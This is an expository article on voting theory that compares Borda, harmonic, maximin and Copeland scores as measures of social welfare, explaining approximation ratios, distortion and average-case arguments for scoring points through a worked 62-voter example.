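# Borda, harmonic, maximin and Copeland scores as measures of social welfare, and what their approximation ratios show

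## How the scores are computed and what the ratios compare

A voting rule takes the preferences of a group and returns a winner. Many rules give every candidate a number, called a score, and elect the candidate with the highest one. The best-known of these rules, the Borda count, is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who with the Marquis de Condorcet began the mathematical study of voting in the eighteenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the field that grew out of their work covers how a group can reach a coherent collective decision and how it can rank its options by social welfare.

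Only the order of the scores matters for picking a winner, so doubling every score would not change who is elected. But researchers also use scores to measure how bad a wrong choice is. They divide the score of the candidate who should have won by the score of the candidate who did win. A ratio of 2 means that the first candidate would have been twice as good for the voters only if the scores are proportional to how good each candidate is for them.

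How much a poor approximation ratio matters depends on what the score measures, and specialists disagree about that. In *Approximating Voting Rules from Truncated Ballots*, Ayadi, Ben Amor and Lang (2020) computed these ratios for several rules and suggested that a poor ratio matters less where the score has a weaker claim to measure social welfare. Judging that suggestion requires exact definitions of the scores and of the social welfare they might measure.

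### Scores from places on the ballot

Each voter ranks all m candidates without ties. The list of the n voters' rankings is the profile. Ayadi and colleagues illustrate their rules with a profile of 62 voters and four candidates, and it is small enough to carry every definition that follows:

- 20 voters rank a first, then d, c, b.
- 10 voters rank b first, then c, d, a.
- 15 voters rank c first, then d, b, a.
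- 17 voters rank d first, then c, a, b.

A positional scoring rule assigns points to each place on a ballot, with no place worth more than the one above it. The candidate with the most points across all ballots wins. Plurality, the rule used in most everyday elections, gives 1 point for first place and 0 for every other place. Veto gives 1 point for every place except the last, so each voter in effect votes against one candidate. With m candidates, Borda gives m−1 points for first place, m−2 for second, and so on down to 0 for last.

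With four candidates, the Borda points for first to last place are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Candidate d is first on 17 ballots, second on 35 and third on 10, so its score is 51 + 70 + 10 = 131. Candidate a is first on 20 ballots, third on 17 and last on the other 25, so its score is 60 + 17 = 77.

Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues introduced the much newer harmonic score in *Optimal social choice functions* (2015), hoping it would join plurality, veto and Borda among the standard scores. It gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on down to 1/m for last place among m candidates. Borda points fall in equal steps, but harmonic points fall steeply at the top and then flatten out. With four candidates, the step from first place to second is six times the step from third to last. Candidate d gets 17 + 35/2 + 10/3, about 37.8. Candidate a gets 20 + 17/3 + 25/4, about 31.9,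 which is much closer to d than under Borda because a's 20 first places count for more.

*Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) uses "harmonic rule" to mean a lottery. A fair coin decides between two draws. One gives every candidate the same chance, and the other gives each candidate a chance proportional to their harmonic score. On the 62 ballots, this lottery would elect d about 27% of the time and a about 25%, whereas the positional rule with the same points always elects d.

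### Scores from head-to-head counts

A second family of rules uses the number of voters who prefer one candidate to another, for each pair of candidates. The table below gives these counts for the 62 ballots. Each entry is the number of voters who prefer the row's candidate to the column's.

| | to a | to b | to c | to d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 37 | 20 | 20 |
| b | 25 | – | 10 | 10 |
| c | 42 | 52 | – | 25 |
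| d | 42 | 52 | 37 | – |

A majority is 32 or more. Candidate d has a majority against each of the others, so d is the Condorcet winner. Candidate b loses to every other candidate and is the Condorcet loser. Many profiles have neither, since majority preferences can form a cycle.

A candidate's maximin score is the smallest number in that candidate's row, which is the candidate's support in their worst pairwise contest. Candidate d does worst against c and scores 37, while a does equally badly against c and d and scores 20. The Copeland score gives a candidate one point for each rival beaten and half a point for each tie, regardless of the size of the majority. Candidate d scores 3, and a scores 1 because it beats only b.

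Borda scores can be computed from the same table, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* shows with a different example. A candidate earns one point for each rival ranked below it on a ballot, so second place among four earns two points, and the Borda score is the sum of the candidate's row. For d, this is 42 + 52 + 37 = 131. The maximin score is the lowest entry in the same row. The harmonic score cannot be computed from the table, because it depends on the candidate's place on each ballot, with second place earning half a point, and the table does not record places.

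The table lists all the scores. Its last column gives a's score ratio, which is the best candidate's score divided by a's. A ratio of 1 means that a has the best score, and larger ratios are worse.

| Rule | a | b | c | d | Score ratio of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 20 | 10 | 15 | 17 | 1 |
| Veto | 37 | 25 | 62 | 62 | 1.68 |
| Borda | 77 | 45 | 119 | 131 | 1.70 |
| Harmonic | 31.9 | 24.3 | 35.2 | 37.8 | 1.19 |
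| Maximin | 20 | 10 | 25 | 37 | 1.85 |
| Copeland | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Plurality elects a. Borda, harmonic, maximin and Copeland all elect d, and veto leaves c and d tied. The truncated versions of these rules in Ayadi and colleagues reduce to plurality when each voter names a single favourite, so an organiser who asked for one name, hoping to approximate any of the four rules that elect d, would get a instead.

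Under all four rules, a is the wrong winner and d should have won. The ballots are the same each time, but the ratio between the two candidates' scores ranges from 1.19 to 3. If d is better than a for these 62 people, it is better by a single factor, so at most one of the four ratios can be that factor.

### Utility and welfare

Judging which figure is right, if any, requires a measure of good that does not come from the voting rule. The usual measure is utilitarian. It assumes that each voter has a utility for each candidate, a number of at least zero that expresses how much good the candidate's election would do that voter. A candidate's welfare is the sum of these utilities over all voters. This approach requires that such utilities exist, that they can be compared between voters, and that their sum is what should be maximised. Boutilier and colleagues state these assumptions and concede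 that none holds in every setting where people vote.

However, voters report only their rankings, not their utilities. A voter's utilities fit a ranking if no candidate has more utility than a candidate ranked higher. Equal utilities are allowed, but breaking these ties with small enough differences changes the totals below by an arbitrarily small amount.

Most work in this area also uses unit-sum utilities, which are scaled so that each voter's utilities add up to 1 over all the candidates. Boutilier and colleagues justify the scaling as a way to give voters equal weight. Without some scaling, a single voter with an enormous utility for one candidate could outweigh everyone else. An alternative scaling sets each voter's favourite at 1 and least favourite at 0, and the same ballots can then support different conclusions about welfare than they do under unit-sum scaling.

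Now take the 62 ballots and give the voters the following unit-sum utilities.

| Voters | How each voter's 1 unit divides | Total to a | Total to d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (a, d, c, b) | all to a | 20 | 0 |
| 17 (d, c, a, b) | a third each to d, c and a | 5.67 | 5.67 |
| 15 (c, d, b, a) | a quarter to each of the four | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 10 (b, c, d, a) | all to b | 0 | 0 |
| All 62 | | 29.4 | 9.4 |

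Every line is consistent with its ballot, and a is now the best candidate by a wide margin. Candidate b follows with 13.75, and c and d tie for last. Yet Borda, harmonic, maximin and Copeland all place candidate a below one that is worth less than a third as much. The supporters of a care a great deal who wins, while the 17 voters who put d first would be just as content with c or a, and the 15 who put c first do not care at all. The ballots don't show these differences because a ranking records only the order of a voter's preferences, not their strength.

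If every voter's utilities instead fall in equal steps, 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0, each candidate's welfare is one sixth of its Borda score, so d's welfare is 1.70 times a's, the same as the Borda ratio. If utilities are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, the welfare ratio equals the harmonic ratio of 1.19. Any positional score is proportional to welfare when all voters have utilities proportional to its points. Whether a positional ratio means anything for welfare therefore depends on how close real voters' utilities are to those proportions.

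### Score ratio and distortion

The profile, the rule and the chosen candidate determine the score ratio. The welfare ratio depends on the voters' utilities, which the ballots only partly determine, so the standard approach is to take the worst case over all utilities consistent with the ballots. The computer scientists Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced this idea in 2006 under the name distortion.

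*Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) gives the current definition of distortion in three steps. If the utilities are known, the ratio is the welfare of the best candidate divided by the welfare of the chosen one. If only the profile is known, the distortion of the choice on that profile is the largest value this ratio reaches over all unit-sum utilities that fit the ballots. The distortion of a rule is the largest distortion of its choices over all profiles, and for rules that always name a single winner it grows with the number of candidates.

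With the utilities in the table above, d's welfare ratio is 29.4/9.4, or about 3.1. Other utilities also fit the ballots, so d's distortion on this profile is at least 3.1 and may be higher. A theorem of Ebadian and colleagues makes the exact value easy to find. They proved that in some worst case, each voter divides the unit equally among the top r places of the ballot and gives nothing to the rest, where r can differ between voters. This holds because every unit-sum utility that fits a ranking is a weighted average of such equal splits. Testing a proposed distortion D means subtracting D times the chosen candidate's welfare from the rival's welfare. Each voter adds a separate term to that difference, and the term is linear in the voter's utilities, so an average of splits can never contribute more than the best single split.

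With four candidates, each voter has four splits to choose from. The ratio of a's total utility to d's is largest when the 20 supporters of a give a everything, the 17 who rank d first split equally among all four candidates, and the other 25 give everything to their own favourites, b or c. Each of those 17 voters then gives a quarter to d, the least a first choice can get, and a quarter to a. Candidate a ends up with 24.25 and d with 4.25, a ratio of about 5.7. No other utilities that fit the ballots give d a worse ratio, so d's distortion on these ballots is about 5.7.

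Candidate a can do slightly worse still. Suppose the 20 supporters of a each divide their unit of utility equally among all four candidates, so that a receives 5 in total. Suppose also that voters who rank c first give c their whole unit, and those who rank c second split theirs between c and their favourite. Candidate c then receives 33.5, which is 6.7 times as much as a. Some utilities that fit the ballots make d about 6.6 times as good as a, while others make a 5.7 times as good as d, so the ballots don't determine which of the two is better.

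Candidate d has a perfect score ratio of 1 under Borda, harmonic, maximin and Copeland, but its distortion is 5.7. A score ratio of 1 shows only that the rule in question would have made the same choice. Unless a separate argument ties the score to utilities, a ratio of 1, 1.19 or 3 doesn't show whether the choice is good or bad for welfare.

The two quantities are easy to confuse because both have worst-case versions and are described in similar terms. Ayadi and colleagues look for the profile on which truncation causes the greatest loss in score, and they sometimes call the result "score distortion". They search over ballots and use the score as the measure of social welfare, whereas distortion on a profile is defined by holding the ballots fixed and searching over utilities.

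### Names that mislead

Maximin is not a positional rule, although it often appears in lists beside Borda and harmonic because all three elect the candidate with the highest score. Maximin scores can't be added up from ballot to ballot as positional scores can. If one ballot ranks x, y, z and another ranks z, y, x, then y has a maximin score of 0 on either ballot alone, because the only voter prefers another candidate to y. On the two ballots together y has a score of 1, since one voter prefers y to x and the other prefers y to z.

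The difference can change the winner too. Endriss (2017), in *Voting Rules*, gives a profile of seven voters: three rank x, y, z; two rank y, z, x; one ranks y, x, z; and one ranks z, x, y. Candidate x beats each rival by 4 to 3 and wins under maximin. But x and y have three first places each, and y has three second places to x's two, so no positional rule can put x ahead of y. Maximin always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one, because that candidate has the support of more than half the voters against every rival, while each rival has less than half against the Condorcet winner. A theorem by Peter Fishburn, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows that every positional rule fails to elect the Condorcet winner in some profiles.

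A candidate's maximin score is the smallest number of voters who prefer that candidate to a rival, taken over all rivals, and it can be computed from rankings alone. It is unrelated to the maximin principle associated with the philosopher John Rawls, which judges an arrangement by how well the worst-off person fares. The Rawlsian measure, which Boutilier and colleagues mention as an alternative to the sum of utilities, takes a minimum over people and requires their utilities. Candidate d's score of 37 is the number of voters who prefer d to c, and it would be the same however badly any of the other 25 voters fared under d.

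"Social welfare function" is the easiest of these terms to misread. In the tradition of Kenneth Arrow, an economist whose work helped launch modern social choice theory, it means a procedure that turns a profile into a ranking of the candidates from socially best to worst. Used this way on the 62 ballots, Borda returns the order d, c, a, b and discards the scores, including the 131 and the 77. A ratio cannot be computed from this output because it contains no amounts of welfare.

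Some researchers instead treat the score itself as welfare. In *Bayesian Vote Manipulation*, Lu, Tang and colleagues (2012) use "social welfare" in a broad sense to mean the score under any rule that has one, including maximin and Copeland, and measure the harm done by dishonest voters as a loss of score. They call this approach nonstandard and warn that they do not mean a sum of utilities. By this definition, twice the score is twice the welfare. It is only worth asking what a ratio shows about welfare if welfare is defined separately, so that the score could be an inaccurate measure of it.

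Papers also differ in which score they divide by which. *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates* (Bentert and Skowron, 2019) divides the chosen candidate's score by the best score, so its values never exceed 1 and higher is better. Calculated this way, electing candidate a on the 62 ballots achieves 0.59 under Borda, 0.84 under harmonic, 0.54 under maximin and 0.33 under Copeland. A guarantee of at least 0.5 in this form is the same as a score ratio of at most 2. The paper calls the maximin rule "Minimax".

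## The view that Borda scores estimate total utility

Of the scores in common use, Borda's has the strongest claim to estimate welfare, and the argument for it has two steps. First, total utility is a sum over voters, so an estimate of it should be a sum over ballots, as positional scores are. Second, if an observer knows only a voter's ranking, it seems reasonable to guess that the utility gaps between neighbouring places are equal, which gives Borda's points. The first step is sound as long as welfare means a sum of utilities. The second depends on an assumption about which utilities are likely, and other assumptions give quite different points.

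### Adding up over groups of voters

If an electorate is split into two groups, a candidate's total utility in the whole electorate is the sum of the candidate's total utilities in the two groups. Positional scores add up in the same way, but maximin scores don't. In the earlier example of two opposite ballots, y had a maximin score of 0 on each ballot alone and 1 on the two together. Total utility can't increase like this when the groups are combined, because two totals of zero add up to zero.

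The difference affects winners as well as scores. Suppose four voters in a group of ten rank x, y, z; three rank y, z, x; and three rank z, x, y. Under maximin, x wins with 4, against 3 for each rival. In a second group, three voters rank x, z, y and two rank z, x, y, and x wins again, by 3 to z's 2. But when all fifteen vote together, eight prefer z to x and eight prefer z to y, so z wins with 8 to x's 7. A candidate with the highest welfare in both groups would also have the highest welfare overall. The same is true of Borda scores, and here x has the highest in each group and in the combined electorate.

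In 1975 H. Peyton Young proved that this kind of agreement between groups comes close to defining positional rules. His theorem covers rules that accept any number of ballots and return one or more winners. It uses four conditions:

- Anonymity: it makes no difference who cast which ballot.
- Neutrality: if the candidates swap names on every ballot, the winners swap names too.
- Reinforcement: if two groups voting separately have any winners in common, exactly those candidates win when the groups vote together.
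- Continuity: if a group elects a single winner, enough copies of that group will outweigh any other fixed group of voters.

Every positional rule meets all four conditions, and no other rule does.

The theorem narrows the search for an estimate of welfare, but it doesn't involve utilities and gives no reason to prefer Borda's points to the others. Plurality, veto, harmonic and Borda all meet its conditions, and so does even a rule that gives one point for last place and none for any other. The theorem also concerns only who wins. Adding ten points to every place changes no result under a positional rule, but it pulls every score ratio towards 1.

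### The argument for equal steps

Borda gave his own reason in a paper for the French Academy of Sciences dated 1781. He argued that if a voter ranks A above B and B above C, nobody has grounds to say that the voter prefers A to B more strongly than B to C, so the count should treat the two gaps as equal. This argument is weak as it stands, because having no reason to think one gap is larger doesn't give us a reason to think they are equal. A voter could easily adore A and find B and C equally dull.

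Pierre-Simon Laplace justified the idea better in lectures in 1795. He supposed that each voter privately gives every candidate a mark for merit, and that all marks between zero and some maximum are equally likely. He found that the average marks for a given ranking fall in equal steps from one candidate to the next. Individual voters can therefore have gaps of any size between candidates, as long as the gaps are equal on average. Laplace still had doubts about using the method in practice, because voters could rank their favourite's strongest rivals last and so help mediocre candidates win.

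Boutilier and colleagues give a short modern proof. They assume that a voter's utilities for the m candidates are independent draws from the range 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. They then place m+1 points at random on a circle of circumference 1. By symmetry, the m+1 arcs between neighbouring points have the same expected length, which is 1/(m+1) because the arcs add up to 1. Cutting the circle at one of the points and straightening it gives a line from 0 to 1, on which the other m points are the voter's utilities. The kth-ranked candidate has m+1−k arcs below it, so its expected utility is (m+1−k)/(m+1).

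With four candidates, the expected utilities from first place to last are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Each is the sum of the Borda points for that place and 1, divided by 5. With m candidates and n ballots, a candidate's expected welfare is therefore its Borda score plus n, all divided by m+1. For the 62 ballots in the opening example, expected welfare is 38.6 for d and 27.8 for a.

So under Laplace's assumption, Borda scores put the candidates in the order of their expected welfare, but they overstate the ratio between d and a. The expected welfare of d is 1.39 times that of a, while d's Borda score is 1.70 times a's, because a last place scores 0 but is worth 0.2 on average.

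### When the steps should be unequal

Suppose instead that utilities follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so small utilities are common and large ones rare. Among four draws, the smallest is 1/4 on average, and the gaps above it average 1/3, 1/2 and 1. The expected utilities from first place to last are then 2.08, 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25. The step from first place to second is three times the step from third to last.

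This can change the winner. If three voters rank w, x, y, z and two rank z, x, y, w, Borda elects x, by 10 points to w's 9. With uniform utilities, x also has the higher expected welfare, 3.0 against 2.8. With exponential utilities, w has the higher expected welfare, 6.75 against 5.42. The ballots are identical in both cases, so they cannot show on their own which candidate is better.

The exponential figures also apply to unit-sum utilities. If a voter divides one unit among four candidates and every division is equally likely, the expected shares are a quarter of the exponential figures: 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06. Someone who accepts unit-sum scaling and argues from ignorance, as Borda did, should therefore use these points instead of Borda's.

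Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer (2011) showed in *On the Justice of Decision Rules* how the best points depend on the distribution of utilities. If high utilities are more common than low ones, the candidates near the top of a ballot are nearly equal in value and the larger differences lie near the bottom, so the best points are closer to those of veto. If low utilities are more common, as in the exponential case, the best points are closer to those of plurality. If most utilities are near the middle of the range, the best points have large steps at both ends of the ballot and small ones between. If most utilities are very high or very low, the large steps come in the middle.

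*Statistical utilitarianism* (Pivato 2013) gives the best points for each place when there are seven candidates and utilities follow a normal distribution. On a scale from 1 to −1, the top four places get 1, 0.56, 0.26 and 0, while Borda gives them 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. With three candidates and any symmetric distribution, the middle place is worth exactly halfway between the other two, so Borda's points are right even without Laplace's assumption that all utilities are equally likely.

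### What the theorems assume about voters

In all these cases, the best number of points for a place is the expected utility of the candidate in that place. Several researchers have proved versions of this principle under stronger or weaker assumptions.

Robert Weber studied the question in unpublished work from 1978. As Boutilier and colleagues describe it, he assumed that utilities were independent and uniformly distributed, and compared positional rules and a slightly wider class. He found that Borda becomes the best of these rules as the number of voters grows, although he did not measure success by the winner's expected welfare.

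Apesteguia and colleagues proved the principle for any number of voters and candidates and any continuous distribution with a finite average. They assume that every utility is drawn independently from the same distribution, so how much a voter likes one candidate is unrelated to how much that voter likes another. This rules out unit-sum utilities, since a voter who gives most of the unit to one candidate has little left for the rest.

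The average-case theorem of Boutilier and colleagues covers unit-sum utilities. They assume that voters' utilities are independent of each other and drawn from one distribution that treats the candidates symmetrically. A single voter's utilities for different candidates can depend on each other in any way that respects this symmetry. Given the ballots, a candidate's expected welfare is then a sum with one term per voter, and each term depends only on that voter's ranking. Boutilier and colleagues checked that choosing the candidate with the largest sum meets Young's four conditions, so the best rule must be positional.

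They compared the best positional rule with every rule that uses rankings, not just with other positional rules. Under their assumptions, none of these rules, including maximin and Copeland, can produce more expected welfare than it does.

The symmetry makes every ranking of the candidates equally likely. In a large electorate, all the candidates then have almost the same average utility, so, as Pivato points out, it hardly matters which of them wins. Real elections are seldom like that, so he takes the rankings as given and allows them to have any pattern. He assumes only that each voter's utilities are independent draws from a common distribution, sorted to match the voter's ballot. Voters can also differ in how much they care overall, as long as this is unrelated to how they rank the candidates.

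For electorates of this kind, Pivato proved that the rule with the right points elects a candidate whose average utility is within any chosen margin of the best, with a probability that approaches 1 as the electorate grows. This is stronger than a statement about expected welfare because it concerns the welfare that voters actually get, but it applies only to large electorates. *Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026) describes a later article by Pivato (2016) as showing that Borda is very likely to elect the candidate with the most welfare under a range of distributions.

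### Measures of welfare other than the sum

So far, welfare has meant the sum of utilities. In October 2026 Armstrong and Mattei extended the argument to a family of measures called power means. A power mean is calculated by raising each voter's utility to the power p, taking the average, and then taking the pth root. When p is 1, this is average utility, which ranks candidates in the same order as the sum. As p falls, badly off voters count for more. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, known as Nash welfare, which is high only if no voter does very badly. As p approaches minus infinity, only the worst-off voter counts, and as p approaches infinity, only the best-off voter does.

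A power mean is an increasing function of a sum over voters, in which each voter's utility u enters as (u^p − 1)/p, or as the logarithm of u when p is 0. The earlier proof is for a plain sum, so it doesn't carry over directly. But in a large electorate the average of the voters' terms varies little, and over such a small range the function is close to a straight line. Armstrong and Mattei used this to prove that, for any fixed p, the best points for a place are the expected transformed utility there. They made the same assumptions about voters as Boutilier and colleagues, with some added limits on extreme utilities.

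A rule is asymptotically optimal if its shortfall from the best possible rule becomes negligible compared with that of a random choice. This comparison is necessary because, with symmetric candidates, the average welfare under every rule approaches the same value as the electorate grows.

For Nash welfare, the best points are the expected logarithms of utility. With four candidates and uniform utilities between 0 and 1, these are −0.25, −0.58, −1.08 and −2.08, the negatives of the exponential figures in reverse order. The largest step is now between third place and last, so avoiding last places matters most. Armstrong and Mattei also found points that are exactly optimal for a given number of voters n, which are n times the logarithm of the expected nth root of utility. An exact answer is possible because Nash welfare is a product with one factor per voter. When voters are independent, the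 expectation of the product is the product of the expectations, and its logarithm is a sum with one term per voter.

In a large electorate, veto is the best positional rule for the worst-off voter. Many voters rank each candidate last, and the voter who gets the least utility from a candidate is almost always one of them. Veto elects the candidate with the fewest last places, which raises the expected lowest utility, but only slightly. If utilities are uniform, a candidate with K last places among m candidates has an expected lowest utility of about 1/(mK+1). With 1,000 voters and four candidates, this is 0.00104 for 240 last places and 0.00096 for 260. The same reasoning, applied to first places, makes plurality the best rule for the best-off voter.

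Apesteguia and colleagues had earlier derived the exact rule for the worst-off voter in an electorate of any size, and found that it need not be positional. This is compatible with Armstrong and Mattei's result, which holds only as the number of voters grows without limit. In a smaller group, several candidates may have no last places, and veto then ties them even if their expected minimum utilities differ. Nobody ranks c or d last on the 62 ballots, so veto ties them, but d has more first places and more second places than c and therefore a higher expected minimum utility.

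Apesteguia and colleagues also approximated their exact rule with a positional one, replacing the distribution of utility at each place with an exponential distribution that has the same average. For four candidates and uniform utilities, this gives points of 1, 0.89, 0.67 and 0. These lean towards veto but do not reach it, however large the electorate. They fall short because the exponential distribution makes utilities very close to zero fairly common at every place. A voter's second-lowest utility is actually rarely that close to zero, because the lowest must be smaller still. Armstrong and Mattei's answer is therefore better founded for large electorates.

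With uniform utilities, the same approximation for the best-off voter gives points proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which are the harmonic points. Harmonic scores are usually used to guard against the worst case, but they therefore also have an average-case interpretation, though one that considers only the best-off voter.

The table gives the best points for four candidates under each combination of measure and distribution, scaled so that first place gets 1 and last place gets 0.

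| Measure of welfare | Utilities | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Uniform (Borda) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Sum | Normal | 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Sum | Exponential | 1 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Nash welfare, large electorate | Uniform | 1 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Worst-off voter, large electorate | Uniform (veto) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Worst-off voter, approximation | Uniform | 1 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0 |
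| Best-off voter, large electorate | Uniform (plurality) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best-off voter, approximation | Uniform (harmonic) | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0 |

A second place can be worth anything from nothing to as much as a first place, but the choice of points often doesn't change who wins. On the 62 ballots, a overtakes d only if a second place is worth less than about a tenth of a first place on the table's scale, and only the plurality row meets this condition.

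Armstrong and Mattei also considered lotteries that elect each candidate with a probability proportional to its score. Such a lottery amounts to picking a voter at random, then a place on that voter's ballot with a probability proportional to its points. If voters are independent and candidates symmetric, a voter's first choice has the highest expected welfare of any place on the ballot. Plurality points, which count only first choices, are therefore best for every value of p, including p = 1, and Borda loses the advantage it has when the highest scorer always wins. In their simulations, lotteries gained much less welfare than rules that always elect the highest scorer.

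### Simulations and measured ratings

Armstrong and Mattei simulated elections with 100 voters and 20 candidates to find out how much the choice of points matters. They placed each rule on a scale where 0 is the welfare from a random winner and 1 is the welfare from always electing the best candidate. They tried six distributions of utilities, including the uniform and the exponential, and a range of values of p. The best points had similar shapes across the distributions, with late drops for low p and early drops for p above 1. Each of the standard rules did significantly worse than the best points for at least some values of p.

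They also ran simulations that broke their own assumptions. In one set, most voters agreed that some candidates were better than others. As these differences grew, every rule except veto came close to the best result. In another set, they placed voters and candidates at random in a space and made utility fall with distance, so voters were no longer independent. The best points then didn't resemble those of any standard rule, except when the space was a cube. There Borda did almost exactly as well as the best points found by computer search, for every value of p. This is good evidence for Borda in a setting that the theorems don't cover, but the result depends on the shape of the space, and nobody has yet proved it.

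In *Low-Distortion Social Welfare Functions*, Benadè, Procaccia and Qiao simulated a slightly different task, whose output is a ranking of all the candidates. There were ten voters and up to 30 candidates. The voters' utilities were again artificial, scattered around a quality that differed from candidate to candidate. The average welfare from Borda was within 1% of the best possible.

Measured data are much scarcer. Boutilier and colleagues used ratings of jokes, shifted to run from 0 to 20, as a stand-in for utilities. They took the eight most-rated jokes in a public data set and the 50,699 people who had rated all eight. From 100 sample electorates of 100 people each, they computed the points for each rank that would have given the winners the highest total ratings. Scaled to add up to 1, the points were 0.25, 0.15, 0.14, 0.13, 0.12, 0.11, 0.10 and 0. The top and bottom steps are ten times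 as large as each of the five between them.

These points are far from Borda's equal steps and resemble the pattern that Apesteguia and colleagues predict when most utilities are middling. But they do not directly measure how ratings fall with rank. They were selected by computer because they produced good winners in the sample, and quite different points can produce the same winners.

Boutilier and colleagues then tested the points on 406 further electorates. The best joke's total rating was on average less than 1.009 times that of the joke Borda chose, and about 1.1 times in the worst case. The learned points did slightly worse than Borda because they fitted the sample too closely. A rule that gave one point to each of a voter's top three jokes did worse, with ratios of 1.011 on average and about 1.15 in the worst case.

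These ratios are very close to 1, but it's hard to know how much of that is due to the rules. A random choice would also have done well if the eight jokes had similar total ratings, and Boutilier and colleagues compared only positional rules. The same problem affects their test with uniform utilities, in which Borda's average loss was well under 1% and shrank as the number of voters grew. With symmetric candidates, the losses from a random choice shrink too. Armstrong and Mattei's scale is more informative because it starts from the welfare of a random winner.

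### Voters who are neither independent nor alike

The most serious objection to the average-case argument is that real voters don't fit its assumptions. Armstrong and Mattei call independence between voters "an assumption quite misaligned with reality". Boutilier and colleagues make a similar criticism of their own average-case model, which is partly why they turned to learning the scoring points from data.

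Independence allows a rule to score each ballot separately. If voters share information, interests or a neighbourhood, other people's ballots carry some evidence about how much a given voter likes a candidate, and a positional score cannot use that evidence. The simulations with voters in a space show the effect, since the best points for each place on the ballot were no longer the expected utilities at that place.

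The assumption that voters are alike also matters. In the opening example, a could be three times as good as d if a's 20 supporters cared much more than the other voters. Pivato lets some voters care more than others, but he explicitly assumes that how strongly people feel is unrelated to how they rank the candidates. A link is plausible when one proposal affects a minority deeply and everyone else slightly.

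We can calculate how strong the link must be to change the result by keeping the uniform utilities but multiplying those of a's 20 supporters by some factor. At a factor of 2, d still has the higher expected welfare, by 50.6 to 43.8, but the ratio drops from 1.39 to 1.16. Candidate a overtakes d only when the factor passes 3.7. Borda's winner on these ballots therefore still has higher expected welfare than a under considerable inequality in how much voters care, although the ratio between the two changes as soon as the factor rises above 1.

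Voters can also differ in how much their utility falls from one place in their ranking to the next. Pivato describes an electorate in which some people are happy with 60% of the options and others with only 10%. One voter can then find their second choice acceptable while another does not, so no single set of points is right for both. He proved that approval voting comes close to maximizing total utility in a large electorate of such voters. Approval ballots show which candidates each voter finds acceptable, and rankings do not.

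## The view that weights should guard against the worst case

The case for Borda depends on an assumption about which utilities are likely. Someone who doesn't trust any such assumption can judge a rule by its distortion instead. Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced this measure in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting* (2006) with software agents in mind. Unlike people, such agents can usually assign an exact utility to each candidate, but an election uses only their rankings.

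### A candidate whom everyone ranks second

Procaccia and Rosenschein showed that Borda's distortion has no upper limit, as Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, report. Four voters and five candidates are enough to see why:

- One voter ranks a first, then x, b, c, d.
- One voter ranks b first, then x, c, d, a.
- One voter ranks c first, then x, d, a, b.
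- One voter ranks d first, then x, a, b, c.

Candidate x has a Borda score of 12, and each of the others has 7. But a voter can rank a candidate second and still get no utility if that candidate wins. If each voter's whole unit of utility goes to their favourite, x has a total utility of 0 and every other candidate has a total of 1. If x has a tiny positive total instead, the ratio of the best candidate's total utility to x's is finite but can be as large as we like.

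Candidate *x* also beats every rival by 3 to 1, so maximin and Copeland elect *x* too, and their distortion is unbounded for the same reason. Electing *a* instead would be a serious mistake by the maximin score, with a score ratio of 3, but it would be much safer by distortion. The voter who ranks *a* first must get at least a fifth of a unit of utility from *a*, which keeps *a*'s distortion on these ballots to about 8.9.

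Only first places guarantee any utility, so plurality does well by this standard. Its winner has at least n/m first places, and each is worth at least 1/m, so the winner's welfare is at least n/m². No candidate can be worth more than n, so plurality's distortion is at most m². When there are fewer voters than candidates, the bound improves to order nm, as *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) notes. ("Order" here means the rate of growth, ignoring constant factors.)

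No other rule that always names a single winner has a distortion of lower order than m². Anshelevich and colleagues sketch the proof. Suppose m−2 candidates share the first places equally, while half the voters rank y second and the other half rank z second. A rule that elects y or z may choose a candidate worth nothing to any voter. If it elects one of the others, that candidate's n/(m−2) supporters may be indifferent between all m candidates, so the winner is worth only n/(m(m−2)). The voters who rank y second may like y as much as their favourite, which makes y worth about n/4. The ratio is about m(m−2)/4, or 20 with ten candidates.

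Plurality therefore does better than Borda in worst-case analysis, even though it ignores everything below first place and Borda did far better in the average-case theorems and simulations. According to Boutilier and colleagues, Procaccia and Rosenschein responded to the high distortion by also studying voters whose utilities equal their Borda points. Boutilier and colleagues considered that assumption far too restrictive and instead kept utilities general and allowed randomized voting rules.

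### The harmonic score as a ceiling

Harmonic points follow from the assumption that each voter's utilities sum to 1. If a voter ranks a candidate in place k, the k−1 candidates above are each worth at least as much to that voter. Together the k candidates are worth at most 1, so the one in place k is worth at most 1/k. Adding these limits over all voters gives the candidate's harmonic score, which is the highest welfare the candidate could have.

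A candidate reaches this ceiling if every voter divides the unit equally among that candidate and everyone they rank higher. The lowest possible welfare is the number of the candidate's first-place votes divided by m. The limits for the 62 ballots in the opening example are as follows.

| Candidate | Lowest possible welfare | Highest possible welfare (harmonic score) |
|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 31.9 |
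| b | 2.5 | 24.3 |
| c | 3.75 | 35.2 |
| d | 4.25 | 37.8 |

The ranges overlap almost completely. The alternatives can't all reach their ceilings at once, because the ceilings add up to about 129 and the voters have only 62 units of utility in total. The harmonic ratio of 1.19 between d and a is a ratio of their ceilings, and the ratio of their actual welfare can be far higher or lower.

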